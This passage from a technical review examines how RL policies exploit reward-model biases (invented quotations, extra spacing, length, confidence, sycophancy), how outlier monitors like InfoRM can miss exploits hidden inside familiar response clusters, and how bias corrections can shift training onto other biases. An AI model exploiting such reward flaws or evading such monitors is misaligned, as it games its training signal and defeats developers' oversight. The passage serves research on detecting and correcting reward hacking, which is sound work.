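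Subtracting the distance from the reward during training also improved the policies. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with Llama3-8B, a policy trained with InfoRM alone won 25.1% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 27.3%. With the distance penalty, it won 42.1% and lost 18.8%. GPT-4 judged both comparisons. The distance evidently contains useful information about bad responses. The win rates are better evidence of this than the low share of outliers in the same runs, because a policy penalized for outliers will produce fewer of them whether or not it has stopped exploiting the reward model.

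An exploit inside a familiar group is unlikely to set off the alarm. For example, Skywork-V2-8B rewards invented quotations, and an answer with an invented quotation can look much like an answer with a real one. If the raters seldom checked quotations, knowing which ones are real wouldn't help predict their choices. The bottleneck is designed to remove information that doesn't help with this prediction, so the two answers could end up in almost the same place. The absence of a new cluster is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A new cluster is a good reason to read some responses, though the alarm may also go off when a policy learns to write an unusually good kind of answer.

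### Biases that a policy may never reach

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the biased text is too far from what the policy normally writes. This is plausible for triple spacing, since none of the sampled responses had it.

The results of Bukharin and colleagues give some support to this view. They suggest that ordinary training misses most of the faults that a dedicated search can find. Overlong training produced successful attacks in only 18% to 24% of the pairs that people judged, while the dedicated search reached 79% to 100%. Even the 18% to 24% may overstate what training found, because replacing words with synonyms did nearly as well. In their simulation, the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

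But rarity protects a policy only as long as it doesn't sample the behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 in their run with Skywork-V2-8B. Triple spacing earned an average bonus of 1.39 for political opinions, so b/β is about 70. In the ideal solution, the policy would use triple spacing in most of these answers even if the original policy did so only once in 10³⁰. In practice, training would never sample such a response, but the policy might reach triple spacing gradually if a few extra spaces already raised the reward. This is at least possible, because in the automatic search the broader attribute of extra spacing between words raised the reward by 0.91 on the prompts tested at that stage.

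The argument from rarity is much weaker for invented details, because language models already produce them. If 5% of a policy's answers to questions about made-up events contained invented details, the bonus of 2.52 that Wang and colleagues measured would raise that share to about 40% with β = 1, and higher with a smaller β.

A developer can therefore rank known biases by how often the current policy shows them as well as by their effect on the reward. These frequencies will change during training, and a new penalty may change them in unintended ways, as the length experiment suggests. A one-line program can count triple spacing in each new batch of responses, but someone has to check the facts to find invented details.

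## Judging an explanation and acting on it

Changing a reward model because of a wrong explanation can make the model worse, so someone should review the explanation first. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Repeating a clustering takes much less work than rewriting hundreds of responses, and the rewriting is wasted if the group being studied doesn't reappear in the new clustering.

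### Stability of the groups

The reviewer repeats the clustering on random subsets of the prompts, say 80% each time, and then with a different embedding model. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two clusterings of the same prompts agree:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), with E = S₁S₂ / N and M = (S₁ + S₂) / 2.

S₁ is the number of pairs of prompts that share a group in the first clustering, and S₂ is the number that share a group in the second. S is the number that share a group in both, N is the total number of pairs, and E is the value of S expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

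For example, if one clustering splits ten prompts into two groups of five and a second swaps one prompt from each group, then S = 12, S₁ = S₂ = 20 and N = 45, so E = 8.9 and the index is 3.1 / 11.1 = 0.28. Eight of the ten prompts kept their group, but about nine of the twelve shared pairs would be expected by chance.

The index can be high even when a small group has been lost. If the first clustering of 1,000 prompts has groups of 490, 490 and 20, and the second divides the group of 20 equally between the two large ones, the index is still 0.96. The reviewer should also check each original group separately, by finding the new group that overlaps it most and dividing the number of prompts in both by the number in at least one of them. This gives 490/500 = 0.98 for each large group and 10/510 = 0.02 for the small one. Below 0.5, the two versions of a group share fewer prompts than they don't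 share, and the reviewer should drop any explanation of that group.

Stable groups can still be arbitrary, because k-means with two clusters will split evenly spread prompts near the middle almost every time. The average reward margins matter more than where the boundaries between groups fall. If lists add 1.5 to the reward in one version of the how-to group and 0.2 in the other, the finding is unstable, however closely the two clusterings agree.

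### Fidelity and the length baseline

The reviewer should next ask for each description's fidelity on unseen examples, since an average can hide several useless descriptions. Some of these examples should come from a second source. A description fails if it fits texts outside the group about as often as texts inside it.

The explanation should predict which of two responses the reward model prefers, and do so more accurately than a rule based only on length. The rule always picks the longer response, or always the shorter one if that works better on a separate set of pairs. Suppose the rule is right on 660 of 1,000 pairs and the explanation on 700. If the explanation alone is right on 120 pairs and the rule alone on 80, the difference of 40 is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. But if the explanation's accuracy falls from 70% to 53% when the two responses are nearly equal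 in length, it mostly described length.

The reviewer has to measure the effect of length within each prompt, because pooling responses across prompts brings in the prompt offset and the fact that some questions need longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts with five reward models. The correlation between reward and length had an average size of 0.32 when they pooled all the responses and 0.10 within prompts. Its direction also varied between models. It was +0.17 for an older OpenAssistant model and −0.06 for one from AllenAI.

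### Editing and coverage

Editing is worth the effort only for explanations that pass these tests. The reviewer runs the add and remove tests with more than one rewriter and includes a control rewrite that changes only the wording. The explanation fails if the reward changes with just one rewriter, or changes as much in the control. Some properties can be tested with a fixed template instead of a rewriter. For example, Fein and colleagues tested for overconfidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer.

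Finally, the reviewer should check whether the explanation covers the policy's current responses, starting with a distance threshold like InfoRM's. If the threshold flags 1% of the original sample but 12% of current responses, more of the policy's responses are now unlike those used to test the explanation. A new exploit can also appear within an existing group, so the reviewer should repeat the prediction test on pairs of current responses. If the explanation predicted 70% of choices in the original sample but predicts only 55% on current pairs, it needs to be redone.

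### Four methods compared

When Wang, Mu and colleagues introduced CoCo, they compared it with three other methods. SARM uses an autoencoder inside the reward model, and *What's in My Human Feedback?* uses one on difference vectors. The third, a sparse mixture of experts, is their own earlier method and describes each expert by its routing weights. They measured fidelity by rank correlation with a language model's judgements, much as Movva and colleagues did. Their other measures of components use only each component's top-ranked pairs.

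| Data and method | Fidelity | Agreement with full model (%) | Choice changes on removal (%) | Full model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, SARM | 0.162 | 68.3 | 1.4 | 62.7 |
| Reddit, *What's in My Human Feedback?* | 0.232 | 62.6 | 8.9 | 65.5 |
| Reddit, sparse mixture | 0.344 | 61.6 | 2.2 | 70.4 |
| Reddit, CoCo | 0.421 | 92.9 | 7.2 | 68.6 |
| 700K, SARM | 0.063 | 64.4 | 0.7 | 75.7 |
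| 700K, *What's in My Human Feedback?* | 0.202 | 59.7 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| 700K, sparse mixture | 0.264 | 87.9 | 0.6 | 84.4 |
| 700K, CoCo | 0.357 | 97.4 | 1.3 | 83.6 |

CoCo has the highest fidelity on both datasets, but even its descriptions are only approximate. If the component and the judge each picked one of two responses, and picked each equally often, CoCo's correlation of 0.42 would mean they agreed on 71% of pairs, and SARM's 0.16 would mean 58%. Guessing would give 50%. A developer can use such descriptions to decide which pairs to read, but shouldn't use them to predict how the model will treat a new response.

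*What's in My Human Feedback?* has the highest rate of choices changed by removing a feature, partly because only about four of its features are active in an average pair, so each accounts for a large part of the decision. The published version of SARM can have 192 active at once. Even so, removing a feature leaves more than 90% of choices unchanged on the pairs where that feature is strongest. CoCo's rate varies erratically with the number of experts. On Reddit it was 6.6% with 5 experts, 0.1% with 10, 7.9% with 20, 0.5% with 30 and 3.1% with 50. The comparison used 20, a number carried over from the earlier paper.

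CoCo's 97.4% agreement on 700K, a general collection of preference pairs, is less impressive than it looks. The other experts were on average only 1.7 points less accurate on the same pairs, so the experts mostly agree with one another. Three of the 20 descriptions for this dataset all read "Exact adherence to output-format constraints." Three others contrast a longer answer with a brief or concise one, but Wang, Mu and colleagues report no length baseline to show how much these add.

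The comparison was run by the researchers who developed two of the four methods, and researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own. They averaged CoCo and the sparse mixture over five training runs but ran the other two methods once, and *What's in My Human Feedback?* used a different data split and 32 features instead of 20. Its fidelity here is also below the 0.33 that Movva and colleagues reported on their own datasets, perhaps because the data are harder or the reproduction is less careful. CoCo's advantage over the sparse mixture is better supported, and it recurred with a different base model (0.344 against 0.205). The ranking of the autoencoder methods needs an independent test. The ranking may matter less to a developer who already has a reward model, because *What's in My Human Feedback?* is the only one of the four methods that doesn't require training a new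 one.

### Correcting a bias as a test

An attempt to repair the reward model tests the explanation further. If a bias comes from one direction in the hidden state, deleting that direction should remove the bias and leave other judgements alone. Fein and colleagues tried this on the OpenAssistant and AllenAI models and three from the Skywork-V2 family. They averaged the final hidden states of responses with a property, subtracted the average for responses without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. The corrected hidden state and reward are

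h′ = h − (p · h)p,

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

For length, they used school maths problems. A small language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise, before (%) | Expanded, before (%) | Concise, after (%) | Expanded, after (%) |
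|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

For the OpenAssistant model, the correction strongly supports the explanation. Its accuracy on expanded solutions fell to about chance, so it had been rewarding length and little else. The four newer models have the opposite bias and give lower rewards to correct solutions when they are long. Deleting the direction closed most of this gap in three of them, but in Skywork-V2-8B the gap only narrowed from 7.5 points to 5.5, so most of it must have another cause. The small model that expanded the solutions may have made them less clear, in which case a lower reward would be right.

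The correction worked better for overconfidence than for answer order. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy against a direct wrong answer by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, hedging changed accuracy by at most four points for every model. The results for answer order were mixed. In multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the OpenAssistant model, but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-V2-8B.

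The correction did not work for sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24% to 63% of the questions they got right without the suggestion. Deleting the direction for agreement also removed useful agreement. On maths questions that the AllenAI model would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. The explanation "the model rewards agreement" is therefore true but doesn't show how to fix the model, because the model should reward agreeing with a user who is right.

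The evidence for a style bias is weaker. Fein and colleagues correlated the reward with how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, but this could be because such text is better. They also pooled 2,400 prompts, so differences between prompts may have contributed to the correlations.

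Deleting the directions for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benefits for selecting responses were also small. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when each reward model picked the best of 64 maths solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved by 3.6 points, while none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points.

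### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias often directs training towards another. In their length-penalty experiment, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

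The reward model in that experiment, Skywork-V2-8B, was 27 points less accurate in Fein and colleagues' test when the correct answer was hedged. Its preference for confident answers may therefore have added to the penalty's effect, although that preference alone hadn't made the policy more confident.

An example adapted from Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows why a fixed test set can't reveal this in advance. A reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and the correction removes length. All three have a variance of 1 in the original policy's responses, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β = 1, ideal training raises each property by its own weight in the reward plus its correlation with length, as long as length still counts. The outcome then depends on correlations in the policy's responses:

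| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence gain, before → after correction | Quality gain, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

The correction succeeds in the first row. In the second, it improves quality but makes the policy more confident. In the third, it shortens responses but makes the policy more confident and lowers quality. In the fourth, it lowers quality and leaves confidence unchanged. All four rows use the same reward model and test set, so every score computed on the test set is also the same.

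Lamparth and colleagues define "substitution" broadly, to cover any change in another unwanted property when quality doesn't improve, even if that property becomes less common. In their printed proof it does become less common, which most developers would welcome. The length experiment is better evidence for the worrying case, in which the other property becomes more common, but it covers one policy, one reward model and four runs per setting.

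Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the corrections failed. Five of the works did show quality falling in some setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. One of those two, a length calibration by Huang and colleagues, cut the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The calibration also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in picking the best of 64 maths solutions from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues report the same comparison in a paper that shares three authors with Lamparth and colleagues' paper, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

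A correction can also change the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, deleting the hedging direction shrank the average margin on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. If all margins shrank equally, training a policy on the corrected rewards with the same β would be like training it on the original rewards with β nearly four times as large. The policy would then exploit the reward model less even if the correction had fixed nothing. A fair comparison of the two reward models therefore requires rescaling the rewards before training.

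Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run. The developer should report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Sycophancy is included because shorter answers can be more sycophantic. In 14,375 answers about personal conflicts where other readers had blamed the person asking, those that sided with that person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, Lamparth and colleagues' own length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

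### Relabelling, retraining or monitoring

Relabelling is justified when the raters' choices caused the problem and are wrong by the developer's own standard. To check this, the developer should have people who haven't seen the original labels judge a random sample of the selected pairs, and relabel only if they mostly disagree with those labels. A loose description of a feature does less harm here than elsewhere, because the feature's values select the pairs. Movva and colleagues greatly improved safety by swapping the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs. But if raters knowingly preferred informal answers, swapping their choices replaces their taste with the developer's, and an explanation can't justify that. The developer should also retrain with the same number of randomly chosen swaps for comparison.

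Retraining on edited pairs needs stronger evidence. The property should change the reward under several rewriters, people should agree that it makes responses worse, and the current policy should produce it or be close to doing so. The retrained model should also be compared with one trained on ordinary extra data, because such data accounted for much of the improvement in RewardExplainer's debiasing. Deleting a direction takes less work and is easy to undo, so it can be tried first, as long as the corrected model passes the same test on new policy outputs.

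In other cases, the developer should only monitor the property. This applies when an explanation predicts choices but editing the property doesn't change the reward, when the property, like agreement, is good in some contexts, or when the policy hardly ever shows it. The developer needs a reliable way to count the property and should decide beforehand what increase will prompt action. In a batch of 1,000 responses, a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 10 cases, roughly three times the usual random variation. For a property that appears once in 10,000 responses, a doubling would be undetectable in a batch of that size.
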